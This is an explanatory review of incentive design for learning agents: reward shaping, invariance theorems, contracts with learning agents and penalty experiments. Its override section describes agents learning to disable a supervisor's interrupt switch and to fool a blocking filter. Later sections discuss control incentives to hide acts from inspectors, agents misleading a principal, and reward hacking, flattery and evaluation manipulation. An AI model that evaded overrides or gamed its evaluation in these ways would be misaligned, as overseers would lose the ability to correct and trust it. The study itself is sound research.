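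A fine can also take this form, but then the agent eventually gets it back. Suppose the potential is −3 in every state where the vase is broken and zero elsewhere, including at the dock. The robot loses 3 points when the vase breaks and regains them when it docks, so the fine can't change the best route. A penalty meant to deter an optimal agent must therefore fall outside the class that Ng and colleagues identified.

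The shift also cancels for a logit agent that chooses by action values. Each action's weight becomes

$$e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-\Phi(s))} = e^{-\beta\Phi(s)}\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)} ,$$

and the factor e^(−βΦ(s)) is the same for every action in the state, so it drops out of the probabilities. This requires action values that count the whole future. A short-sighted agent that looked only at the next reward would see a bonus of 1 for setting off on the short route and a loss of 1 for setting off on the long one, and the shaping would change its choice.

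### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Any other transformation of the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive constant, may make a suboptimal policy optimal unless the designer assumes more about the environment.

The converse is that any reward change that is not potential-based alters the best behaviour in some environments, though not necessarily in all. A lasting fine of 3 for the vase is not potential-based, yet the robot's best route is still the short one. The owner can tell this only by knowing the lengths of the two routes and the chance of a breakage. In another flat, where the long route took four moves, the same fine would change the best route. A designer who knows nothing about how the environment works can be sure of preserving the best behaviour only with a potential-based change.

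Other forms of added reward also leave the optimal policy unchanged, but they require more knowledge or more bookkeeping. Bahrpeyma reviews several developed for curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states and can change the optimal policy. Generalized Reward Matching cancels every bonus with a deduction before the episode ends, adjusted for discounting. It works if no deduction comes before the bonus it cancels. ADOPS corrects the bonus at each step using the learner's own value estimates, so that worse actions stay worse. Its guarantee needs a further assumption about how the learner converges.

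### Optimal and Boltzmann policies

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out exactly which reward changes leave each kind of policy unchanged in a given environment. They were studying how to infer rewards from behaviour, and observing a policy cannot distinguish between two reward functions that both produce it. The same result also shows which imposed incentives have no effect.

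For optimal policies, the condition is that some function Ψ of the state satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under the old reward. Here *R*₂ is the new reward, *S′* is the state that follows, and Ψ plays the part of the new value function. The inequality leaves a lot of room. A designer can make a bad action a thousand points worse, or somewhat better, as long as it stays below the best one.

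A Boltzmann policy makes a logit choice over optimal action values with a fixed β. Skalse and colleagues prove that only potential-based shaping, S′-redistribution and combinations of the two leave its choice probabilities unchanged in every state. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward, as when the owner replaces a fine of 2 for a broken vase with a charge of 1 for every pass. The same result holds for a variant of the policy that also gives weight to randomness in its future choices.

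The household robot shows how far the two classes differ. The table assumes no discounting and, for the logit agent, β = 1.

| Change to the rewards | Best responder's route | Logit agent's share of short route |
|---|---|---|
| None | short | 88% |
| Potential-based bonus for nearing the dock | short | 88% |
| Fine of 2 for a broken vase | short | 73% |
| Charge of 1 for every pass of the vase | short | 73% |
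| All rewards and charges doubled | short | 98% |
| Fine of 6 for a broken vase | long | 27% |

Doubling all rewards does nothing to the optimal agent, but for the logit agent it is the same as doubling β.

These equivalences may fail when the environment changes. In the robot's flat, half the passes break the vase, so a fine of 3 for a broken vase and a charge of 1.5 for every pass both give the short route an average return of 5.5, compared with 5 for the long route. If the owner moves the vase to a spot where the robot always knocks it over, the fine lowers the short route's return to 4, and the robot takes the long route. Under the charge, the short route's return is still 5.5, so the robot keeps taking it.

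Skalse and colleagues prove a strong version of this. Whatever expected rewards one picks for the actions whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward function that was equivalent to the original in the old environment gives exactly those values in the new one. The proof relies on rewards that can depend on an action's outcome and not just on the action itself. The result means that an observer who records all of an agent's behaviour in training may still be unable to tell which incentive it would be responding to elsewhere.

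### Effects on learning

All of these results concern the optimal policy. Shaping may greatly change how an agent behaves while it is still learning, which is why designers use it.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what shaping does to a Q-learner. When the learner makes a move with reward *r*, the error it corrects is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) .$$

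Grouping each potential with the estimate for the same state gives

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\big] .$$

This is the error of an unshaped learner whose table holds *Q* + Φ in place of *Q*. If the two tables initially differ by Φ, both learners make the same correction after the same experience, so the tables always differ by Φ. The two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities under any rule that depends only on differences between the action values in a state, such as greedy, ε-greedy or Boltzmann choice. Potential-based shaping therefore has the same effect as adding Φ to the learner's initial values.

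The best potentials are the true values of the states. In the corridor from the first section, where three moves lead to a reward of 1 and the discount is 0.9, the three cells have true values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With these as potentials, the shaped reward for every correct move is exactly zero, and the shaped reward for a step back from the second cell to the first is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, or about −0.17. A learner that starts with zeros in its table already has the right estimates for the correct moves, and it lowers its estimate for the step back after trying it once.

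A bad potential acts like a bad initial estimate of values, so it can keep an agent from ever learning the best behaviour, even though it does not change which behaviour is best. Wiewiora notes that if the initial values are below the true ones, the time a learner needs to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the initial values are optimistic and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially.

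Potential-based shaping may have no effect on policy-gradient training. If a trainer scores each whole response with one undiscounted return and compares several responses to the same prompt, the shaping bonus adds the same −Φ(*s*₀) to every return. The baseline shifts by the same amount, so the updates don't change. The bonus can make a difference only if the training method assigns credit to separate steps.

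Wiewiora's equivalence does not fully hold for neural networks, whose estimates for different states share weights. Müller and Kudenko (2025) stress in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial Q-values and the task's own rewards. Bahrpeyma reports their finding that adding a constant to the whole potential measurably improved learning in deep networks, although this changes nothing important in the idealised theory.

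A likely reason is that adding a constant *k* to the potential lowers the reward for each ordinary step by (1 − γ)*k*. With γ = 0.99 and *k* = 10, that is 0.1 points per step. An agent whose network starts with estimates near zero then tends to rate the actions it has tried below those it hasn't, so it explores more. A negative constant has the opposite effect.

Designers often revise a potential during training, for example by basing it on the agent's latest value estimates. According to Bahrpeyma, credits and deductions still cancel only if the deduction for leaving a state uses the same version of the potential as the earlier credit for arriving there. Systems that learn from stored experience can break this rule if they update the credit for a past move but keep the old deduction.

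### Final states and step charges

The proof also depends on how a run ends. Suppose a robot can finish at the dock for 10 points or in the kitchen for 6, and the designer gives the kitchen a potential of 5 to mark it as a halfway point. The start and the dock have a potential of 0, and there is no discount. If the run stops in the kitchen and the robot keeps the credit, finishing there earns 11 points, more than the dock's 10. Setting the potential of every final state to zero removes the extra 5 points. Trainers need to take the same care when they cut runs off at a time limit. Bahrpeyma warns that a learned potential function is not guaranteed to be zero at the end unless the designer imposes that value.

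A fixed penalty per step leaves the best behaviour unchanged in a task that never ends, but can change it when the agent is able to end the task. If every state has a potential of 10 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives a penalty of 1 per step, since 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. But the final state must have a potential of zero, so a neutral scheme would give a penalty of 10 on the last step. A fixed penalty of 1 leaves out 9 of that, which makes stopping early attractive.

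For example, suppose a task without discounting gives a reward of 10 for success and takes 20 steps, and the agent can also quit after one step. With a penalty of 1 per step, finishing totals −10 and quitting totals −1, so the best policy is to quit. With a penalty of 0.1, finishing totals 8 and quitting totals −0.1, so the best policy is to finish. Quitting becomes better when the penalty exceeds 10/19, or about 0.53 per step.

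The switching point is lower for an agent that often fails. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* and uses all 20 steps whether or not it succeeds, quitting becomes better once the charge exceeds 10*p*/19. For an agent that succeeds one time in ten, the switching point is about 0.05. A charge of 0.1, which does no harm to a skilled agent, therefore makes quitting the better choice for a beginner, and the beginner may learn to quit before it learns the task.

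A penalty for each step can also make a faster but less reliable method the best choice. Suppose an agent can use a 20-step method that always works or a 15-step method that works 90% of the time. The reliable method is best if the penalty per step is below 0.2, the fast one is best between 0.2 and about 0.64, and quitting is best above that.

### When an incentive to respond exists

The results so far require a full list of rewards and probabilities, but sometimes an analyst knows only which variables affect which. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) use causal influence diagrams to show how much can be worked out from that alone. These are graphs in which arrows show causal influence and each node is a decision, a utility (a quantity the agent tries to maximise) or some other variable.

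By their definition, there is a response incentive on a variable *X* if, under every optimal policy, some change to *X* would change the agent's decision. They prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive if and only if three conditions hold:

1. A chain of arrows leads from *X* to something the agent observes before deciding.
2. A chain of arrows leads from the decision to a utility.
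3. The observation is informative about that utility, given the decision and everything else the agent observes.

The third condition uses d-separation, a standard way to tell from the arrows whether one variable can carry information about another once certain others are known.

In their example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online and cares about the students' test results. The number of graduate students in the class affects attendance, and the lecturer knows this number, so it can have a response incentive. Students' illness also affects attendance, but it has no response incentive because the lecturer can't know about it in advance. The lecturer does know the reviews of a recent paper, but these have no response incentive because they don't affect the test results.

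Under the criterion, a fine has no effect on an optimal agent if the agent has no information about the fine's size when it decides, if the fine goes to an account that doesn't enter the agent's utility, or if the decision doesn't influence anything the agent values. If the criterion's conditions hold, the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. A fine that falls equally on both of the robot's routes can meet them and still leave the decision unchanged, because the arrows don't represent amounts.

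Carey and colleagues also define a control incentive, which applies to variables that the agent benefits from influencing through its decision. A control incentive is possible wherever the diagram has a chain of arrows from the decision through the variable to a utility. For example, an agent might be fined for an act only when an inspector detects it, and the agent's choices might affect detection. Such a chain then runs through detection, so the agent may benefit from hiding the act as well as from avoiding it.

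Like best response, the method assumes the agent can find the optimal policy. Carey and colleagues call its predictions imperfect for that reason.

### Agents whose actions are overridden

Developers can also interfere with an agent's actions directly. A supervisor may stop a robot before it reaches the stairs, or a filter may replace a dangerous command with a harmless one. The agent may lose reward when this happens, so it could have a reason to avoid the supervisor. Whether it learns to do so depends on the learning algorithm.

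Orseau and Armstrong studied interruptions that temporarily replace an agent's policy with a fixed one. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) summarises their result as showing that Q-learning ignores such interruptions. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, does not, but a modified version called Safe Sarsa does. Langlois and Everitt extend the analysis to a much wider range of overrides, including ones that depend on the agent's whole policy. They distinguish the action that the policy picks from the action that the agent carries out.

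Suppose a robot is three moves from its dock. Reaching the dock gives a reward of 10, and each move subtracts 1. After the first move the robot is in a corridor, where its owner overrides it half the time with the action "stop", which ends the run with no further reward. The robot can instead take a five-move route to the dock, past a switch that disables the override.

Q-learning values a state by its best action. In the corridor, "go on" is worth 8 and "stop" is worth 0, so the state is worth 8, which makes setting off through the corridor worth 7. The detour is worth 5, so the robot enters the corridor every time, however often the owner stops it.

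Sarsa values a state by the action that follows. If the algorithm uses the action the robot actually carried out, the corridor is worth the average of 8 and 0, which is 4, and setting off is worth 3. The detour now looks better, and the robot learns to disable the override.

The result for Q-learning depends on what counts as an action. If the training data recorded the interruption as something that happened to the robot after it chose to go on, the value of "go on" would fall to 4, and Q-learning would choose the detour too. Q-learning also responds to ordinary fines, because they change the reward for the action the agent carries out.

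Langlois and Everitt prove results for four learning objectives:

- Methods that search for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, find the best policy with the override in place. They have an incentive to steer away from situations where overrides occur, and also to pick actions, or even shape the policy's internal structure, so that the supervisor does not step in.
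- Q-learning's objective yields the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode the agent.
- A version of Sarsa that updates from the action the policy would have picked gives the same result as Q-learning.
- The version of Sarsa that updates from the action carried out can learn to avoid states where overrides occur. It ignores the effect of an override on the current action, and its equations sometimes have no solution.

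Leike and colleagues had found the same contrast between Q-learning and Sarsa in experiments. They suggested that it arose because Sarsa learns about the policy it is following (on-policy), while Q-learning learns about a different one (off-policy). The third objective is evidence against this explanation, since it is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

An agent that ignores what it knows about overrides generally earns less reward than it could, as *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes. A supervisor may still want such an agent, because one that takes overrides into account may learn to evade them. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter meant to block its actions. But ignoring overrides is a drawback when they are accidental. A robot trained with Q-learning will not learn to avoid damage to its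 motors if the damage acts by changing which actions the robot carries out.

These results describe the behaviour that learning eventually reaches, given enough experience of every action, and Langlois and Everitt's experiments agree with them. The policy-gradient methods that developers use on language models are closer to the reward-maximising case. If the trainer credits the action the model chose, and the return reflects the supervisor's response, the updates favour actions that lead to higher total reward, including the effect of the override. A model trained this way would have an incentive to avoid the override.

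## Principal–agent theory applied to learning agents

Economists study imposed incentives as the principal–agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, wants a good outcome, and an agent, such as an employee, bears the cost of the effort that makes a good outcome likely. The principal sees the outcome but not the effort, so a contract can tie payment only to the outcome. Economists call the resulting difficulty moral hazard, because the agent can skip the effort and blame bad luck. (When several agents share one outcome, each may also leave the effort to the others, a problem that researchers have since tested on language models.)

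The standard theory assumes a best-responding agent, which reads the contract and works out how much effort pays best. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus et al., 2024) studies an agent that learns how much effort to make from past payoffs. This is closer to how training works, and it changes which contract is best for the principal.

### A contract with three levels of effort

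In the main example, a project is worth 1 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the principal pays the agent only for success. The agent has three options: idling, which costs nothing and never succeeds; moderate effort, which costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time; and full effort, which costs 1/2 and always succeeds.

A best responder moves up to the next level of effort when the pay for success exceeds the extra cost divided by the extra chance of success. The switching points are therefore (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3 for moderate effort and (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 for full effort. If the principal pays just over 1/3, the agent succeeds half the time and the principal keeps 2/3 of each success, earning 1/3 per round. If it pays just over 2/3, the agent always succeeds and the principal keeps 1/3 of each success, so it again earns 1/3 per round. No other fixed pay earns the principal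 more.

Payments cannot be negative in this model. Otherwise the principal could charge the agent 1/2 up front and let it keep the whole value of a success. The agent would then make the full effort and the principal would earn 1/2.

### Three standards for a learner

Suppose the same job repeats for *T* rounds and the principal may change the pay each time. Write *u_t*(*a*) for the payoff that action *a* would have brought the agent in round *t*, and *a_t* for the action it took. The agent's regret is the amount it would have gained by sticking to the best single action throughout:

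$$\text{Regret} = \max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(b)-u_t(a_t)\big] .$$

A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds, *T*, grows. Regret is calculated with the sequence of contracts held fixed, although the principal might have offered different pay to a different agent.

Swap regret is a stricter test. It allows a separate replacement for each action, such as "idle in every round where you made a moderate effort, and change nothing else". If *f* is the replacement rule,

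$$\text{Swap regret} = \max_f \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(f(a_t))-u_t(a_t)\big] .$$

A no-swap-regret learner drives this quantity, per round, to zero as well.

A mean-based learner is defined by how it chooses actions rather than by how well it performs. If the total an action would have earned so far trails another action's total by more than δ*T*, the learner picks it with probability at most δ, where δ goes to zero as *T* grows. Several common algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of a learning rate times the action's past total. This is logit response applied to the sum of past payoffs instead of current payoffs.

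### The free-fall contract

Now let the principal pay just over 2/3 for the first 600 of 1,200 rounds and nothing after that. The table gives the agent's average payoffs.

| Effort | Per round at pay of 2/3 | Per round at no pay | Total after 600 rounds | Total after 1,200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1/6 | −1/6 | 100 | 0 |
| Full | 1/6 | −1/2 | 100 | −200 |

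During the first 600 rounds, the pay is just above the switching point, so full effort has a slightly higher total than moderate effort and a mean-based agent chooses it. When the pay stops, the total for full effort falls by 1/2 per round and the total for moderate effort by only 1/6, so the agent drops to moderate effort almost at once. It stays there until the end, because the total for moderate effort remains higher than the total for idling until round 1,200, when both are zero.

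The agent earns 100 points in the first half and loses them in the second. The principal earns 1/3 of a point per round in the first half, for a total of 200 points. In the second half, it receives free successes half the time, which are worth another 300 points. Its total is 500 points, or 5/12 per round. This is 25% more than the 400 points it would earn under the best fixed contract.

Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract. They prove that some contract of this form is optimal against a mean-based agent when the only outcomes are success and failure, because such an agent in effect best-responds to the average pay so far. As long as the agent's action stays the same, only the total pay matters, not its timing. Paying earlier keeps the average high for longer, so the principal gets more rounds of high effort for the same money.

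With more possible outcomes, a free-fall contract is not always the best schedule. In one example with four actions and four outcomes, the best free-fall contract earns the principal at most 0.753 per round, while a different schedule earns at least 0.764. Nobody knows whether any algorithm can find the best schedule in general.

### Which learners would keep working

Under the same contract, an agent that best-responds to the current pay would stop working from round 601. The principal would end up with 200 points, half of what a fixed contract would have earned.

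Many reinforcement learners are not mean-based either. The Q-learning rule from the first section, with a constant step size of 0.2, gives recent payoffs far more weight than old ones. Suppose that when the pay stops, its estimates for both kinds of effort are about 1/6, with the estimate for full effort slightly higher. If it always picks the action with the highest estimate, it makes the full effort twice and the moderate effort four times before idling, so the principal gets six rounds of unpaid work instead of 600.

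A policy-gradient learner that has settled on full effort may keep working longer after payments end, and a model with fixed weights won't stop unless its input mentions that they have ended.

### Why no-swap-regret agents are safe

The agent in the example has no regret, because its total is about zero and so is the total for the best single action. But it has large swap regret, because idling in the 600 rounds where it chose moderate effort would have raised its total by 100 points.

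A no-swap-regret agent cannot lose in this way. In the rounds where it makes a moderate effort, that effort must be close to a best response to the average pay over those rounds, because otherwise switching to another action would have brought a clear gain. The principal earns the same from those rounds as if it had paid that average every time. No fixed pay earns the principal more than 1/3 per round, so it can't average more than that over these rounds. The same argument covers the other two actions. Guruganesh and colleagues take the general result from earlier work on repeated games by Deng, Schneider and Sivan.

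With only two actions, having no regret implies having no swap regret. The household robot chooses between two routes, so any no-regret algorithm would keep it safe from a free-fall contract, which works only if there is a third, intermediate action for the agent to fall to.

### When the principal does not know the horizon

The example depends on the principal knowing that the job will last 1,200 rounds. If the job continues, the principal has to start paying again, because the agent is about to stop working. Paying just over 1/3 keeps the agent at moderate effort and earns the principal 1/3 per round. The principal keeps the 100 extra points it has gained but adds no more, so its advantage over the best fixed contract falls from 25% after 1,200 rounds to 12.5% after 2,400 and 2.5% after 12,000.

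To repeat the free fall, the principal would first have to raise the average pay, which costs more the longer the history is. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that no schedule, even a randomised one, can keep a given percentage advantage at every horizon in a wide enough range. In the example, their bound rules out a 10% advantage only if the longest possible horizon is about 150 times the shortest, but a much narrower range may be enough. They also show that if free fall helps at a known horizon, some advantage remains over any finite range of horizons, though it may be tiny.

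### When both sides gain

The principal's gain does not always come at the agent's expense, as it does in the three-action example. Suppose success is worth 80 and the agent has four options, with costs of 0, 1, 25 and 61 and chances of success of 0, 1/8, 1/2 and 1. The best fixed contract pays the agent just over 10% of the value of a success. The agent then chooses the option that costs 1, so the agent earns almost nothing and the principal earns about 9 per round.

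A principal facing a mean-based agent for 900 rounds can pay just over 90% for the first 800 rounds and nothing for the last 100. The agent takes the most expensive option while it is being paid, then switches to the option that costs 25. The principal averages about 11.6 per round and the agent about 7. The high initial pay leads the agent to do far more valuable work, and the short unpaid period makes that pay worthwhile for the principal.

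A no-swap-regret agent would give the principal no reason to depart from the 10% contract, so it would earn almost nothing and end up worse off than the learner with the weaker guarantee. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that such cases survive small changes to the payoffs. In auctions, by contrast, a seller can take the whole surplus from a mean-based buyer.

### A principal that has to learn the agent's rewards

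So far the principal has known the agent's costs. *When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) studies a principal that sees which option the agent chooses but never what the agent gets out of it. Economists call a problem with hidden preferences adverse selection. One of the paper's examples is a utility company that pays another firm to reserve battery capacity for the grid without seeing that firm's profits.

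If the agent knew its own rewards, the principal could learn about them by varying the bonuses. For example, an agent that chooses A when the bonus for B is 1, but chooses B when the bonus is 3, must value A between 1 and 3 points more than B. But the agent in this model is still learning its rewards, so it may choose A even when the bonus is 3 because it hasn't yet found out how good B is. The principal would then overestimate the bonus needed to get the agent to choose B.

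Dogan and colleagues allow for such mistakes by looking for the rewards that make the agent's past choices look least wrong. Write *s_a* for the estimated reward of option *a*, *b_{t,a}* for the bonus on it in round *t*, and *a_t* for the agent's choice. The principal picks the estimates that minimise

$$\sum_t \Big[\max_a\,(s_a+b_{t,a}) - (s_{a_t}+b_{t,a_t})\Big] ,$$

which adds up how far each choice fell short of the best available one. Choices reveal only differences between rewards, so the principal fixes one reward at zero.

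The principal offers random bonuses in some rounds to gather information. In the others, it offers the smallest bonus that should get the agent to make the choice it wants, plus a safety margin. The share of random rounds shrinks over time, but more slowly than the agent's error rate. Dogan and colleagues assume that the agent's chance of choosing wrongly in round *t* falls at least as fast as 1/√*t*, up to a logarithmic factor, and show that a simple ε-greedy agent meets this condition. Their guarantee applies only after an initial period, by the end of which the agent has mostly learned its own rewards. Someone who sets bonuses or fines by watching an agent early in training may therefore be basing them on the agent's mistakes.

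Compared with a principal that knew all the average rewards, this one loses at most about *T*^(11/12) in total over *T* rounds, again ignoring a logarithmic factor. The average loss per round goes to zero, but halving the bound on it takes about 4,000 times as many rounds. The bound covers any agent whose errors fall fast enough, and a particular agent may be much easier to learn about.

Such an agent makes mistakes but does not try to mislead the principal. An agent that knows its own preferences and understands how the principal learns might try. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) models an agent that can depart from its best response to shift the principal's estimate of its preferences. Each departure reduces the agent's payoff in proportion to the square of the departure's size, but the shifted estimate can bring the agent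 better incentives in later rounds.

They cap the expected sum of squared departures at a budget *C*. In the worst case, the principal's total loss over *T* rounds grows like log *T* when *C* is small, in proportion to *C* when it is larger, and never faster than *T*. If *C* grows in proportion to *T*, the average loss per round need not shrink. Better estimation does not remove the problem, because a principal that could tell two kinds of agent apart very accurately would give one kind a good reason to imitate the other.

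Manipulation can also help the principal. Güçlü and colleagues give an example in which the principal's learning rule is biased and the agent's attempts to mislead it partly cancel the bias. As the budget grows, the principal's loss first falls and then rises.

### Effort that nobody measures

A contract can also fail because the outcome it rewards covers only part of what the principal wants. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that an agent with several tasks shifts effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI systems. They argue that reward hacking (scoring well by a route the designers did not intend) follows from five axioms:

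1. The quality of a piece of work has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation captures fewer dimensions than quality has.
3. The agent's effort responds positively to the evaluation.
4. The agent has limited resources to divide among the dimensions.
5. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does a fixed share of all pairs of tools.

The main result uses the first four, along with a specific model of the agent. The principal values dimension *i* with weight *w_i*, and the evaluation rewards it with weight *r_i* if it is measured. The agent acts as if the weight were

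$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if dimension } i \text{ is measured,}\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it is not,}\end{cases}$$

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of its behaviour that the evaluation drives. The remainder reflects the principal's own aims, which the agent has taken on. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort, with diminishing returns in each dimension. Since unmeasured dimensions lose the most weight relative to their true value, they receive too little effort.

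Suppose a coding agent must write programs that pass tests and that people can read, but the grader checks only the tests. The principal gives each quality a weight of 1, and the reward also gives passing tests a weight of 1. The agent has 100 units of effort, and each quality equals the square root of the effort put into it. The agent puts weight λ on reward and 1 − λ on the principal's goals. At λ = 0, it divides its effort equally, which is best for the principal and gives a total quality of 14.1. At λ = 0.5, it puts 80 units into passing tests and 20 into readability, and total quality falls to 13.4. At λ = 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and total quality is 10.9.

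If the reward weight on tests rises to 4 while λ stays at 0.5, the agent puts 96 units into passing tests, and total quality falls further, from 13.4 to 11.8. Readability suffers even though it carries no penalty.

In this model, the principal does best by offering no reward. With *r* = 0, the agent again divides its effort equally, because it always spends its whole budget and partly shares the principal's aims. The agent in the free-fall example shares none of those aims, so a permanent contract without pay gets no effort from it. A trained model's good behavior comes largely from earlier rewards, so λ may depend on the rewards that the designer removes.

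### Do trained systems satisfy the axioms?

The first axiom is easy to accept for most work. A useful program has to be correct, safe and readable, among other things. Tasks with a single clear criterion, such as winning a board game, are exceptions.

The second axiom is also easy to accept, but it does not support the proof. Wang and Huang state it for any way of reducing many dimensions to fewer, while their model assumes that the evaluation measures some dimensions and omits the rest. A single score that adds test quality and readability reduces two dimensions to one, so it satisfies the axiom. Yet an agent that maximises this score divides its effort equally, as the principal wants.

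A single score is enough if it gives feedback in the right direction. Distortion arises when the score's weights differ from the principal's, which doesn't depend on the number of scores. This counts against Wang and Huang's reply to a similar objection, which is that a single score gives feedback in only one direction and leaves all the others uncontrolled. Real graders often have the wrong weights. If the people who rate answers can't tell a pleasing error from an unwelcome truth, a reward model trained on their ratings will overvalue pleasing answers. Wang and Huang explain flattery by language models in this way, and they attribute needlessly long answers to graders that favour length. These claims are about particular graders, so a designer has to check them case by case.

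They propose a distortion index, which divides the agent's effective weight on a dimension by the principal's weight. A designer can estimate the reward weights from a reward model before deployment by measuring how its score changes with each quality. Estimating λ requires comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. They claim that an index above 1 on a measured dimension means the agent puts too much effort there, but this need not be true when the effort budget is fixed. Suppose three equally valuable dimensions have indices of 1.1, 5 and 0.5. In the square-root model, the dimension with an index of 1.1 gets about 5% of the effort, when it should get a third. The index is useful for comparing dimensions, but it does not show on its own which ones get too much effort.

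Wang and Huang regard the third axiom as undeniable, since alignment training would otherwise have no effect. Training in general clearly changes behaviour, but a model can still ignore a particular penalty, such as one that every sampled answer incurs equally. The proof also requires the agent to behave as if it maximised one fixed weighted sum. Wang and Huang suggest checking this by varying the agent's budget and the costs of different kinds of effort, to see whether its choices stay consistent.

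The fourth axiom, limited resources, holds for any computer, but it is less clear that qualities compete for those resources. A model that reasons longer may produce an answer that is both more accurate and more coherent, and training can improve several qualities at once. Wang and Huang accept that such links weaken the distortion, but argue that some remains unless improvements in the measured dimensions fully carry over to the unmeasured ones. The theoretical model fits best where a resource visibly runs out, such as an agent's allowance of tokens or tool calls.

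The fifth axiom is the most doubtful. It requires a fixed share of tool pairs to interact however many tools there are, so the number of dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools. If each tool interacts with only ten others, the number of dimensions grows linearly and evaluators can keep up. Wang and Huang rule out the case where no tools interact, but not this one.

Even if all pairs interact, their conclusion that reward hacking grows without bound does not follow from falling coverage. Suppose evaluators check five dimensions per tool, λ is 0.5, and all weights are 1. In the square-root model, the results are:

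| Tools | Dimensions | Share measured | Loss of total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 10% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1% | 0.5% |

The loss rises and then falls as fewer dimensions are measured, because when almost everything is unmeasured, the few measured dimensions draw little effort away from the rest. Wang and Huang prove that some distortion exists whenever a dimension goes unmeasured, but not that it increases as more dimensions go unmeasured.

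They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will put effort into making its work harder to evaluate, because ordinary effort has diminishing returns. In the terms of the previous section, the agent would have a control incentive on the evaluation. They acknowledge that their argument is incomplete, because it does not show in general that the gain from such manipulation keeps rising with capability.

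Wang and Huang's prediction about tools is easier to test. An experimenter could give the same model more and more tools and check whether quality falls on dimensions that the evaluation leaves out. Wang and Huang list such experiments as future work.

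## Training experiments that vary a penalty

If an agent keeps incurring a penalty after training, it may get a higher return by incurring the penalty than by avoiding it, or it may have failed to learn how to avoid it. To tell these apart, an experimenter can compare the agent's return with that of another policy under the same rewards. If the other policy gets a higher return, the agent has not found its best response, and more training or exploration might still change its behaviour.

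### Penalty size in simulated cyber defence

In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) trained agents to defend a simulated company network. In the original version, the defender loses 0.1 to 1 point while the attacker has administrator access to a machine, depending on the machine's importance, and 10 points when the attacker disrupts the central server. It also loses 1 point whenever it restores a machine to its initial state, because this interrupts people's work.

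Bates and colleagues compared these penalties with three alternatives. They trained 15 agents for each combination of penalty version and scripted attacker, of which there were two. Training ran for 75,000 episodes and used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They scored every agent on the original penalties, so the results are comparable. The table gives average scores over 100 steps, and scores nearer zero are better.

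| Penalties in training | Attacker that knows the network | Attacker that has to explore it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All divided by 10 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All multiplied by 10 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Only the 1- and 10-point penalties multiplied by 10 | −15.7 | −42.2 |

Multiplying or dividing every penalty by ten leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so a best responder would score the same in the first three rows. The agents did score the same against the first attacker, although those with the smallest penalties took longer to reach that score. Against the second attacker, the agents with the smallest penalties stopped improving at about −43. They failed to learn a policy that scores −17, which is better under their penalties too. Bates and colleagues suggest that small, rare penalties give too weak a signal. PPO also added a small bonus for random choice. Because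 the bonus didn't shrink with the penalties, it pushed these agents towards logit response with a lower sensitivity, but this doesn't explain why shrinking the penalties did no lasting harm against the first attacker.

The last row is harder to interpret because the change altered the relative size of the penalties. If the penalty is 1 point for restoring a machine and 0.1 points per step for leaving a minor machine in the attacker's hands, restoring the minor machine makes up for its penalty after 10 steps. If the penalty for restoring is 10 points, this takes 100 steps, the length of the longest test. The agents may therefore have had good reason to leave some machines compromised. But they may also have failed to learn, since their score is close to that of the agents that did. Scoring them on the penalties they trained with would help to show which explanation is right.

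A later study by the same researchers, *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026), tested whether detailed penalties are needed. They trained 25 agents per condition and judged them by how many machines the attacker compromised. In the simpler of their two simulators, the best agents received +1 when no machine was compromised, −1 when all were, and nothing otherwise. They did better than agents that were also penalised for individual defensive actions. The worst agents received only the −1 for total compromise, so they got no reward for stopping an attack early.

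The agents with simple rewards also used costly defensive actions sparingly, although their rewards included no penalty for using them. One likely reason is that each unnecessary action uses up a turn. An action can therefore put the agent at a disadvantage even when it carries no explicit penalty, and a response model that counts only explicit penalties would leave this out.

### IncentRL and the effect of a small penalty

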